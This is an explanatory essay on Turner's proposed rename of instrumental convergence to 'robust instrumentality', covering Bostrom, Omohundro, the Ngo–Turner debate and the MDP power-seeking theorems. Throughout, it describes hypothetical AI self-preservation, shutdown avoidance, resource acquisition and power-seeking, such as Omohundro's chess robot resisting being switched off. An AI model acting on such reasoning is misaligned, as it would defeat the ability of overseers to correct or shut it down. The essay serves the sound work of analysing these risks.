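# "Robust instrumentality": Alex Turner's proposed new name for instrumental convergence

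## What does the instrumental convergence thesis say?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means are useful for a wide range of ends, so that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue the same means. Staying operational and acquiring resources are the standard examples. Writers on AI safety rely on the thesis because it would let them predict something about an advanced AI system without knowing its goals. In December 2020 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed renaming it "robust instrumentality", arguing that the thesis describes no process that converges. Whether the new name is better depends on what the thesis is, and people use the old name for at least three different claims.

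A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it leads to something else. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner and Riggs, 2019) illustrates the difference with travel. If you had to get as fast as possible to a randomly chosen point on Earth, you would probably start by driving to the nearest airport. You don't value the airport for itself, but you would begin with the same drive whether you were going to Lima or Oslo. You wouldn't need the airport if the point were close enough to reach by car or, as Turner and Riggs add, if you had a private jet that could fly anywhere. But the drive is useful for most long trips, given the means that most travellers have.

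### From "drives" to "convergence"

The forerunner of the thesis is Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his account, such systems will model and improve themselves, turn their goals into an explicit utility function (a numerical score for how desirable each outcome is) and protect that function from modification. They will also protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

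Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, uses a chess robot as its main example. The robot's only goal is to play chess. It will resist anyone who tries to switch it off, even if no programmer gave it a fear of death, because it can't play chess once it is off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources for much the same reason.

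Omohundro described a process of learning and self-improvement through which almost all powerful systems will "converge on a particular architecture", that of a rational economic agent. He argued that irrational preferences waste resources. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and end up no better off. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws, even before any competitor exploits them.

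The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name and standard formulation. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests a felt urge that willpower sometimes resists. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies, because it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other goals, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it. Turner likewise objects to Bostrom's name because of what it suggests.

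Nick Bostrom claims that several instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that an agent that attains them is more likely to achieve its goal, and that this holds for many different final goals and in many different situations. From this he draws a conclusion about behaviour, that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Bostrom discusses five candidate instrumental goals. Self-preservation is useful because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. Goal preservation, which he calls goal-content integrity, is useful because an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals later if it still has them. Resources matter because, with mature technology, an agent could use space, time, matter and energy for almost any purpose. The other two are cognitive enhancement and better technology.

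He gives exceptions to most of these. Software that can make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any one copy. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence. He concedes less about resources. Even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources after the last one to keep checking that there really are 32, if it had no better use for its efforts. He also warns that the thesis makes behaviour only partly predictable, because we may foresee that a superintelligence will pursue resources without knowing how it will do so.

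### Three claims under one name

Writers use "instrumental convergence" for each of these:

- (a) The action is useful for many different goals.
- (b) Ideal agents, meaning agents that always do what serves their goals best, would take the action under many different goals.
- (c) Agents that people produce by training will take the action.

Bostrom asserts (a) outright in the half of his sentence that defines "convergent". He then infers something close to (b). By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so his "intelligent agents" approach the ideal as their intelligence grows. He adds that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons it has, which is why he concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence. His argument doesn't involve training, so deriving (c) from his sentence requires adding that training produces agents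 with final goals and that these agents are good at pursuing them.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the sentence in the same place. He calls the first half Goal Realization and the second half Goal Pursuit, and observes that many later authors state the thesis as a claim about usefulness alone, then assume or argue that pursuit follows. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses both senses. He first describes the thesis as the claim that certain goals are useful for achieving a very wide range of further goals, which is (a). He then formalises the idea that pursuing these useful goals is instrumentally rational given most final goals, which is (b).

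A strategy can be useful without being what an ideal agent would choose. *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki article on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the debate about the name took place, counts a strategy as convergent only if the best policies for most goals fall within it. In the article's example, you want to get to San Francisco, and one seller offers you a plane ticket for $20,000 while another charges $400. Compared with doing nothing, buying the expensive ticket would help with any goal that requires being in San Francisco, but it is the best choice for hardly any of those goals.

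This gap is wider when the action is described more narrowly. "Acquire resources" covers so much that the best plan for most goals probably involves acquiring some. "Acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is far narrower, and there is probably a better way to get them. The usual candidates on Bostrom's list are all broad, which is largely why the step from (a) to (b) looks so easy for them.

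Thorstad has a different worry about the same step. Money would help him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent has several goals at once, and a means that serves some of them can damage the rest. One could correctly reply that (b) concerns everything the agent cares about, including scruples, so robbery is not the best action for Thorstad. But this reply concedes his point that counting the goals an action would help does not tell us what an agent with all of those goals would do. He also wants a separate argument about how far agents would pursue such means, since most people pursue money and very few pursue control over humanity.

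### A small formal model

Arguing precisely about (b) requires a setting in which "the best action for this goal" has a definite meaning. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses Markov decision processes (MDPs), the usual model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards). An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. In Pac-Man, Turner and Riggs's example, the state is the whole game screen, and how the player got there makes no difference.

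A reward function assigns a number to each state and stands for one possible goal. The states and actions stay fixed while the reward function varies, so one can drop many different goals into the same environment and compare the best behaviour for each. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To rank policies one also needs a discount rate, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later reward counts. At γ = 1/2, reward one step from now counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. Near 1, the distant future counts almost fully. If a policy takes the agent through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its total is

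R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and where chance plays a part, one takes the average. An optimal policy is one that gets the highest total possible under the given reward function and discount rate.

In a very small environment, an agent starts by going left or right. Left leads to a single final state, A. Right leads to a junction, where the agent chooses between two other final states, B and C. The agent cannot go back, and once it reaches a final state, it stays there and collects that state's reward at every step. Turner and Riggs use the same layout, with candy on one side and, on the other, a waiting state followed by a choice between chocolate and a hug.

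An agent's optimal policy can depend on γ, the weight it gives to future reward, even when its goal and environment stay the same. For example, one reward function gives 0.6 to A, 1 to B, 0.2 to C, and nothing to the start or the junction. An agent that goes left collects 0.6 at every step after the start, for a discounted total of 0.6γ/(1 − γ). An agent that goes right and then to B collects nothing at the junction and 1 at every later step, for a total of γ²/(1 − γ). The second total is larger exactly when γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.5 the totals are 0.6 and 0.5, so the optimal policy goes left. With γ = 0.9 they are 5.4 and 8.1, so it goes right.

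The junction has zero reward under this reward function, so going right, like the drive to the airport, has no value of its own. But it is the only way to reach B or C, so it is useful for any goal under which B or C is highly valuable, as claim (a) says. Claim (b) concerns how many reward functions in the whole collection have an optimal policy that begins by going right. Turner and colleagues prove theorems about questions of this kind.

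### From ideal agents to trained ones

The environment, reward function and discount rate determine which policies are optimal, but the policy an agent learns also depends on its training history. Suppose an agent plays the left/right environment repeatedly, with the rewards above and γ = 0.9. If it goes left in its first few attempts and explores little after that, it may keep going left for 0.6 per step and never discover that B gives 1. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks.

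Poor exploration is the lesser problem, since more training might fix it. The greater problem is that the model assumes the reward function is the agent's goal. In real training, reward is a signal that shapes the system, and the system may end up pursuing something else, or nothing. In May 2023 Turner added a note to the top of the 2019 post, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) draws a related distinction between external optimization, of the function that training rewards, and internal optimization, of whatever functions the system learns to optimize to produce its responses. Good performance on a simple reward may require internal processes far more complex than the reward.

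*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) argues explicitly from (b) to (c). It concludes that a trained agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, assuming that the agent learns a goal during training, that this goal is a random pick from all the goals compatible with the training, that the discount rate is high, and that the agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it met in training. The conclusion seems to depend mainly on the first two assumptions, which are claims about machine learning that reasoning about means and ends could not establish. LessWrong's article leaves (c) out of the thesis. It treats instrumental convergence as a claim about the space of possible agents, not a prediction about what any particular laboratory will build, since designers might deliberately make a system that doesn't hoard resources.

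Recent empirical work still uses the name for (c). *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) introduces a benchmark for how prone language-model agents are to "instrumental convergence (IC) behaviour", such as self-preservation. Leonard Dung is also among the philosophers whom Thorstad quotes for a definition in terms of usefulness alone, so the shift from (a) to (c) can happen within one person's work. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a language model scores another model's responses between 0 and 1, following instructions that define instrumental convergence as an AI "developing unintended intermediate goals" in the service of its assigned goal. This definition omits the comparison across many goals that Bostrom introduced the word "convergent" to express, so a single system with a single goal can exhibit instrumental convergence.

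## Why did Turner propose "robust instrumentality", and is it a clearer name?

In December 2020 Turner rewrote his 2019 post on power-seeking for the LessWrong 2019 Review, in which forum members reassessed that year's posts and chose some for a book. In a short companion post explaining the changes, he credited the change of name to a question from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley.

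Turner had been calling an action "instrumentally convergent" if it was probably optimal for a reward function drawn at random from some distribution. Critch asked him "what, exactly, is doing the converging?" Critch pointed out that the definition involved no limiting process, because "optimal policies just are". A policy can be optimal even if no agent ever learns it.

Turner first considered "instrumentally robust", meaning that the action stays instrumental when the goal changes. He dropped it because readers could think it meant that the agent is being robust for instrumental reasons, like a program that keeps backup copies of itself so it can finish its work. "Robustly instrumental" avoids this reading because "instrumental" describes the action and "robustly" describes how widely it is instrumental.

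The new term appears in the sixth version of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, dated 2 December 2020, which lists Critch as an author. Turner and colleagues call an action instrumental when it helps achieve an objective, and robustly instrumental when it does so for many objectives. They suggest "the robust instrumentality thesis" as a more apt name for Bostrom's thesis, because it "makes no reference to limits or converging processes". The sentence they quote from Bostrom does contain the word "convergent", but he explains it as usefulness across many goals and situations. Nothing in that explanation approaches a limit, so they are right about the content of the thesis. Whether Bostrom chose the wrong word depends on what else "convergent" can mean.

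Turner also defended the definition itself, using a remark from a public debate in September 2019. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had argued in an article that AI would have no impulse to dominate, because it never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers then debated this with them online. Zador wrote that killing all humans was unlikely to be optimal "under most scenarios", and that the scenarios in which it was optimal were probably close to "a set of measure 0", which a random draw has zero probability of landing in.

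Turner took "scenarios" to cover the goals that people might give an AI and the situations it might face. On this reading, Zador was estimating the probability that an action is optimal, which is the quantity Turner's definition uses. This is decent evidence that the definition is natural, since Zador was arguing against the danger and had no stake in Turner's theory. The evidence doesn't favour either name, because someone who calls the result "convergence" can count scenarios in the same way.

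### Does anything converge?

The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... converges to 1. Reinforcement learning researchers use the word similarly, saying that a learning algorithm converges if its policy settles as training continues, ideally on an optimal one. Critch is right in this sense. In the left/right environment, with γ = 0.9 and the rewards given earlier, going right is optimal before anyone has trained an agent.

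The paper does contain a mathematical limit, but it doesn't justify the old name, because it involves one goal at many discount rates, whereas instrumental convergence compares many goals. Turner and colleagues note that as γ approaches 1, the optimal policies for a given reward function eventually stop changing. In the left/right example, the optimal policy switches from left to right at γ = 0.6 and then stays the same.

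"Converge" can also mean that things which start far apart lead to the same place. Roads converge on a town, and biologists speak of convergent evolution when separate lineages end up with similar features, such as the wings of birds and bats. Instrumental convergence fits this sense well. LessWrong's article, which goes back to an account by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes landing on a distant planet and finding a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. You would guess that somebody built it, even with no idea what it was for, because moving energy efficiently is useful for so many purposes. Diamonds and paperclips may have almost nothing in common, but the best way to transport energy would hardly depend on which you wanted to make. So one can answer Critch that the best strategies for different goals converge as roads do, without anything having to move.

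Critch's objection therefore shows that the old name is ambiguous when people use it for claims (a) and (b), about what is useful or optimal. The ambiguity is a problem in a paper on reinforcement learning, where readers will expect the technical sense. It matters much less in Bostrom's paper, which explains the word where it uses it.

The objection fails against claims about agents that learn or improve, because these agents do go through a process. Omohundro's systems converge on a design by rewriting themselves. According to LessWrong's article, agents' strategies also become more similar as the agents become more capable. For example, two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem in the same way than two weak ones, each with its own quirks. Even Turner and colleagues, just before they propose the new name, predict that agents with different goals "will eventually converge"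 on robustly instrumental behaviour once they have had time to learn and plan. In that sentence, "robustly instrumental" describes the behaviour, and "converge" describes how learning agents come to adopt it. Keeping both terms seems more useful than replacing one with the other.

Arguably, a better complaint about "convergence" than the missing limit is that plans with a common instrumental step often share it early on and then diverge. Travellers to Lima and Oslo both start by driving to the airport, then fly in different directions. In the left/right environment, the plans for reaching B and C both lead to the junction and then separate. The comparison with roads only works if you start from the goals and reason back to the first steps.

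### What "robustly instrumental" leaves open

The new term doesn't make clear whether the thesis is about usefulness or optimality. In their introduction, Turner and colleagues use "robustly instrumental" to mean helpful for many objectives, which is claim (a). Their formal definition of "Robust instrumentality" instead compares how likely each of two actions is to be optimal, which is claim (b). Buying the $20,000 plane ticket to San Francisco is robustly instrumental in the introduction's sense, but not under the formal definition when compared with buying a $400 ticket.

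Mistaking "useful for most goals" for "optimal for most goals" matters more than the trouble with "converge", because it may lead a reader to predict that an agent will do something it has no reason to do. Wrongly imagining a limiting process probably won't change the reader's prediction.

"Robustly" may also overstate the claim. Suppose that in the left/right environment each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Turner and colleagues' formula then gives a probability of (3 − γ)/6 that going left is optimal, which is 35% at γ = 0.9. Going right, at 65%, is more probably optimal and so meets their formal definition, but about a third of the possible goals still favour going left, and few people would call that robust. LessWrong's article uses a much stricter standard, under which a strategy is "instrumentally convergent" if it looks as though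 at least 90% of utility functions have their best policies within it. The paper's definition compares two actions, and its own phrase "more probably optimal" describes that comparison better than either name.

### Ngo's objections to "robust"

Turner defended the name in the comments under *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* (Ngo, 2021), a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo objected that Bostrom's thesis covers the final goals an AI could have but doesn't identify which ones training is likely to produce. Replying to a commenter, Ngo borrowed the researcher Ben Garfinkel's comparison to cars. Even if almost all possible ways to put together a car leave out the steering wheel, we learn very little from that about the cars people actually build.

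Ngo therefore proposed a separate "training convergence thesis", under which a wide range of training environments will lead to behaviour aimed at certain goals, such as self-preservation. He described two ways this could happen. An agent might learn some other final goal and work out that survival serves it, or training might make survival a final goal because agents that value it for its own sake perform better. Ngo predicted that sufficiently rich environments and difficult objectives would produce final goals of self-preservation, gaining power, and acquiring resources and knowledge, plausibly for many of the same reasons humans developed them. He didn't expect this for every goal on the usual list. For example, agents trained where self-improvement is impossible would not come to value it for its own sake, though they might later work out that it was useful.

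Turner liked the idea but objected to the label. He wrote that many things can converge during training, and that "convergence" might suggest that the incentives persist in the limit of training, which may be false. He suggested "robust instrumentality thesis (training)", with a separate "robust finality thesis (training)" for goals that an agent learns to value for their own sake. When Ngo offered "training goal convergence thesis" instead, Turner called it "way better", since "goal" could cover both final and instrumental goals. He therefore accepted "convergence" in a name for a claim about training, even though he was arguing against the term "instrumental convergence".

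Ngo thought that "robust" was at least as misleading as "convergence". If you say that life on earth is very robust, people will take you to mean that it would be hard to wipe out now that it exists, not that it would probably have arisen from many different initial conditions. Likewise, "robust instrumentality" suggests a trait that is hard to remove, when it is supposed to mean one that arises widely. Turner replied that optimal actions don't emerge from anything, so there is no question of how they arise.

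This reply seems right for claims (a) and (b). Changing the goal and checking whether going right is still useful tests how hard the trait is to remove, which is the test the thesis calls for. For claim (c), about agents that people produce by training, Ngo's objection succeeds, and Turner conceded it. He gave the example of edge detectors, the parts of an image-recognition network that respond to boundaries between light and dark. Training might produce them in many networks, but he wasn't sure it made sense to call them "robustly instrumental", since an edge detector need not be a means to anything from the system's own point of view. The same problem arises for an agent that has come to value survival for its own sake.

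Ngo also objected that "instrumentality" sounds like a general tendency to reason about means and ends, so "robust instrumentality" could easily mean that most agents will reason this way. Bostrom's claim is about specific goals, such as acquiring resources. Turner suggested using different terms for the different theses, and said he preferred to talk of optimality probability and POWER, his formal measure of power, for precise work on Markov decision processes. But he didn't explain how a newcomer would tell from the words "robust instrumentality" that the thesis is about particular subgoals. The objection to the noun therefore stands for all three claims, but it has little force against the adjective, because anyone who writes that acquiring resources is robustly instrumental has to name the action.

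Ngo and Turner also discussed what the instrumentality is robust to. Ngo usually read "robust" as "stable under perturbations", and he expected most people in machine learning to think of perturbing an agent's inputs or its state and checking whether it still behaved instrumentally. It seemed unnatural to him to perturb the environment and then look for the new optimal policy. Turner answered that in his test the environment stays fixed and only the reward function varies. He calls an action robustly instrumental if it would probably be optimal for a reward function picked at random.

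That clarifies the meaning, but it also shows that the name needed explaining. Earlier in the same thread, Turner had said that "robust" was natural for robustness "against choice of environment", as well as to changes in the AI's design, including its objective. Bostrom's thesis also covers a range of situations, so the broader reading is understandable. Readers have to ask what "robust" means robust to, much as Critch asked what converges in "convergence", though an author can answer either question in half a sentence.

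Ngo suggested "ubiquitous instrumentality" as more accurate, though he didn't find it pleasing. It doesn't suggest that the trait is hard to destroy, but it keeps the troublesome noun "instrumentality", and "ubiquitous" is too strong for a claim that allows exceptions. Turner had thought of "attractive instrumentality", because some subgoals act as attractors when an agent forms a plan. In mathematics, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system tends towards from many starting points. Turner gave up the idea because people don't normally read "attractive" that way. The name would also again have implied the sort of process that Critch had found missing.

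### The cost of switching

When Turner announced the change, he acknowledged its drawbacks: many people were used to "instrumental convergence", and the term had its own Wikipedia page. But he thought that if people were ever going to switch, they should do it then. He expected the rewritten post to appear in the review's book, and he told Ngo that he was ready to rework it if someone convinced him of an even better name before publication.

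Turner thought the difficulty of changing a term depends on how firmly established it is, how widely people use it, and how many of them would have to change. His gut sense was that AI alignment circles could complete the switch within a year or two if researchers agreed the new name was clearer and used it. As a precedent, he noted that researchers had largely moved from "optimization daemons" to "mesa-optimizers" as the name for optimizers that arise inside a system as a by-product of training or search. Ngo replied that "optimization daemon" was a niche working label, whereas Bostrom had been very widely read, so changing one of his core terms would be much harder and would probably confuse many people for quite a while. Turner had already acknowledged that optimization daemons, unlike instrumental convergence, had no Wikipedia page.

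Ngo's argument was stronger, even apart from the new term's failure to catch on. If alignment researchers had switched, newcomers would still have started with books and papers that used the old name, so everyone would have had to learn both. Turner thought this burden was small because he used the new term all the time and could explain it quickly, but the old name is also quick to explain. Ngo agreed that the old name was flawed and said he would keep looking for alternatives, while Turner conceded that his own was clearer only "once explained to the reader".

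## What do Turner's power-seeking theorems prove about robustly instrumental actions?

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (version 6, Definition 5.9) defines one action as more robustly instrumental than another if it has a higher optimality probability, which is the probability that the action is optimal for a reward function drawn at random from a stated distribution. Each ranking applies to one state, one discount rate and one distribution.

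The most robustly instrumental action may still be suboptimal for half of all goals, as a Tic-Tac-Toe position in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* shows. Five of the available moves end the game at once, and a sixth keeps it going, with five more final outcomes still in reach. Suppose each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent cares a lot about the future. The sixth move is then optimal for 50% of reward functions and each of the others for 10%, which makes the sixth easily the most robustly instrumental.

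### Power and probability in the left/right environment

The theorems relate optimality probability to power, which Turner and colleagues understand as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure for a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can get from state s under the reward function R, and the formula averages over the reward functions in the distribution. It subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the reward for its current state whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. For example, a reward of 1 at every step after the current one adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit, and the factor scales this total back to 1.

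In the left/right environment, with independent rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that goes left is stuck in A. A's reward averages 1/2, so A has POWER 1/2. An agent that goes right reaches the junction, where it can pick the better of B and C. The larger of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the junction has POWER 2/3. Neither number depends on γ. Turner and colleagues compare actions by the POWER of the states they lead to, so going right seeks more POWER than going left.

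Optimality probability does depend on γ, and a short calculation gives the formula behind the earlier figure of 65% for going right. Write J for the junction's reward and M for the better of B and C. After the same rescaling, going right beats going left when

(1 − γ)J + γM > A

A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the chance that it falls below any number x in that range is x. The probability that right is optimal is therefore the average of the left-hand side, (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, or (3 + γ)/6. As γ goes to 0, this becomes 1/2, because only the next state matters and A and the junction are equally likely to have the higher reward. When only long-run average reward counts, it becomes 2/3, because the best of the three final states is B or C two times out of three. The junction's POWER is also 2/3, but this is an amount of reward rather than a share of goals, and the two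 values match only because the rewards are uniform.

### How the ranking depends on the distribution

The ranking of two actions may change when the distribution of reward functions changes. In Theorem 5.10 of version 6, with γ = 0.5, an action has probability 1/2 of being optimal under uniform rewards and 0.5375 under a different distribution.

You can get the same number by removing C from the left/right environment, so that right leads to the junction and then only to B. Under uniform rewards, each direction is optimal half the time. If each state's reward is instead the largest of three uniform draws, which makes high rewards common and low ones rare, left is optimal with probability 0.5375 at γ = 0.5. Going left gives the agent A's reward throughout, while going right gives it an average of two rewards. One unusually low reward can pull that average down, so A's reward exceeds it slightly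 more than half the time.

### More power, but less often optimal

When Turner first announced the results in December 2019, he claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah noticed that he had misread one of his theorems. The theorem divided a state's POWER among the possible paths from that state and related each path's contribution to its probability of being optimal. But calculating the contributions already required those probabilities, so the theorem couldn't be used to predict which paths agents would take. Turner accepted the correction in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, noting that he knew of no errors in the proofs. Shah later became a co-author of the paper.

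Shah also suggested an example of the problem. You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career, with the option of college afterwards. Trade school gives you more power, since all three careers remain open. But if only careers give reward and each is equally likely to be your favourite, going straight to college is best two times out of three, because in those cases trade school would only delay the career you want. The 2021 paper's appendix has an environment of this kind, in which one option has POWER 3/4 and optimality probability 1/3, while the other has POWER 2/3 and optimality probability 2/3.

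Theorem 6.2 in version 6 makes the same point with a case where the less powerful option is optimal with probability about 0.91. According to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the rewards are independent draws from a quadratic distribution that favours high values, and γ is 0.12. The probability seems too high. At γ = 0.12, the first state after the start carries 88% of the weight, and the first states in both directions draw their rewards from the same distribution, so neither direction should be optimal much more than two-thirds of the time, regardless of the later states. The theorem doesn't depend on this number, because the college example already shows that more power need not mean a higher optimality probability.

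After the correction, Turner looked for conditions under which the two do go together. Version 6 gave some, but its main results assumed that the rewards of different states were independent draws from the same distribution. Real goals rarely fit this assumption. For example, a goal that rewards one position in a room usually gives similar rewards to nearby positions.

### Swapping the rewards

The 2021 versions, including the one Turner and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, replace independence with a symmetry argument. Take any three different rewards, say 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and assign them to the three final states in every possible order. If only long-run average reward counts, the best first move for each order is as follows.

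| A | B | C | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | left |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | left |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | right |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 | right |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | right |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | right |

Four of the six assignments favour right, whichever three rewards you start with. A reward function's orbit is the set of versions you get by rearranging its rewards among the states, including the start and the junction. If all five rewards differ, the orbit has 120 versions, and 80 of them favour right. You can rearrange a distribution over reward functions in the same way.

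Under Definition 6.5, a comparison holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions agree with it as disagree, ignoring ties. This is weaker than the everyday meaning because an even split counts. Several of the theorems therefore add a condition under which the reverse comparison fails, which means the orbits can't all be evenly split.

The new approach includes the old one as a special case. If rewards are independent draws from one distribution, rearranging the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so the orbit has a single member and the comparison must hold for it. The theorems also apply when you know exactly which reward function the agent has, but then they only describe its rearrangements, so left may still be optimal for that particular agent.

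Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate, but it requires the two sides to match closely. Suppose that going left leads to a corridor that leads only to A, while going right leads to a junction that leads to B or C. If left is strictly better, then swapping the corridor's reward with the junction's, and A's with B's, makes right strictly better, because the agent can now collect on the right exactly what it used to collect on the left. So each reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and the option of C can only make going right better. Without the corridor, the proposition doesn't apply, because the agent would reach A in one step but B in two.

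Theorem 6.13 does not require matching routes because it considers only long-run average reward. It compares sets of long-run patterns, such as staying in one state forever or going round a loop. If one set contains a copy of another and shares no states with the remaining patterns, then for most distributions an agent that maximises average reward is at least as likely to end up in the larger set. In the left/right environment, the larger set consists of staying in B and staying in C.

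### Shutdown and Pac-Man

If a model represents shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, shutdown is one of many possible long-run patterns. If there are 11 states where the agent could stay forever, and one of them is shutdown, then avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions, given independent rewards and a γ close enough to 1. Corollary 6.14 of the 2021 paper gives the more general result that agents maximising average reward tend not to end up in any one such state.

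Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, keeping the game's rules but varying the reward function. If a ghost is to the player's left, going left leads to a "game over" screen that never changes, while other directions leave thousands of long-run patterns available. For most reward functions, the best policy doesn't go left, even though few of these functions resemble the game's usual score.

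The corollary only concerns where agents end up, so it doesn't rule out passing through a state. A robot that can idle in the middle of a room will tend not to stay there forever, but it may well cross that spot on the way to somewhere else. The argument applies to shutdown because an agent that enters the shutdown state can't leave it.

When the action is staying switched on, these results are good evidence for claim (b), that ideal agents would take the action under many different goals. They are weaker evidence when the action is gaining resources. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, reviewing the 2019 post, pointed out that a Markov decision process treats the whole world as one indivisible state, which makes it hard to describe resources or several agents competing for them. In a real-time strategy game, for example, a few resource counts largely determine what a player can do much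 later, so players with different aims compete for those resources. Wentworth thought a model should represent such features directly, and Turner agreed. In the paper, resource accumulation at other agents' expense is only a conjecture.

The theorems also assume a finite number of states and an agent that can observe everything relevant. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold without these assumptions, but they haven't proved it.

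### Does it make sense to count goals equally?

Counting rearrangements gives each one equal weight, but according to a footnote in the 2021 paper, some may be more likely than others in practice. Designers don't choose among them at random, and most rearrangements of a sensible goal, such as winning at football, would reward a mix of unrelated situations.

Ngo had raised a related objection with Turner, that the claim about "most" utility functions depends heavily on how you count them. Turner replied that reward functions usually add up rewards over time, so the same means of earning reward keeps working. But he shared Ngo's suspicion that instrumental convergence might disappear if you sampled uniformly from utility functions that score entire histories of the universe.

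Thorstad argues that counting can't establish what designed systems will do. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, mug her, insult her or murder her, and most rearrangements of the true moral values would count against helping, but that is no reason to expect a moderately decent person to harm her. Turner answers this sort of objection with an analogy. If you had good reason to think that typing random strings would usually make your computer explode, you wouldn't happily start on your thesis just because you weren't planning to type random strings. You would first want to know what caused the explosions.

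The analogy justifies caution but doesn't provide a probability. Thorstad says such results show at most that designers need to use some judgement, and that anyone who thinks the right goal will be hard to specify has to argue for that separately. He is right that the theorems don't contain that argument.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how one divides the world into states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the left/right environment, replacing A with three such states lowers the chance that right is optimal from 2/3 to 2/5, if all the rewards are independent and only the long run counts. Thorstad argues that if agents would see that all the Dreamland states are much the same, counting states was already a poor guide to behaviour, but if the count is a good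 guide, designers could solve the shutdown problem by giving agents a Dreamland.

The first half of the dilemma is stronger. If the three new states always have the same reward, they amount to one option, and the probability returns to 2/3. The count therefore means little unless we know which states the agent's goals distinguish. The second half is less convincing because adding Dreamland changes how many possible goals favour staying there, but not any particular agent's goal. An agent whose best state lies elsewhere would still avoid Dreamland.

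POWER measures how well an agent can achieve its goals, so Thorstad notes that an agent can use its power to shut itself down if that is what it values most. Even an agent that avoids shutdown need not disempower anyone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power from others.

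### Beyond optimal agents

Ngo's other objection was to optimal policies. He argued that in anything like the real world, an optimal policy would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power, and would be more like a cheat sheet with all the answers than skill at a task. Turner at first defended optimality as a simpler problem worth solving before the realistic one. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring this point had made his work much less useful, though he still thought the theorems could apply to goals an agent represents internally and plans with.

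An appendix to the 2021 paper measures power relative to the policies an agent knows, rather than optimal policies. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some policy picks the winning ticket. In the paper's example, one state gives access to two outcomes that are easy to find. Another gives access to three, but two of them each require finding the one correct action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, the first state has POWER 2/3 and the second 3/4. For an agent that hasn't found the two hidden actions, the second state is worth only 1/2, so the first gives it more power.

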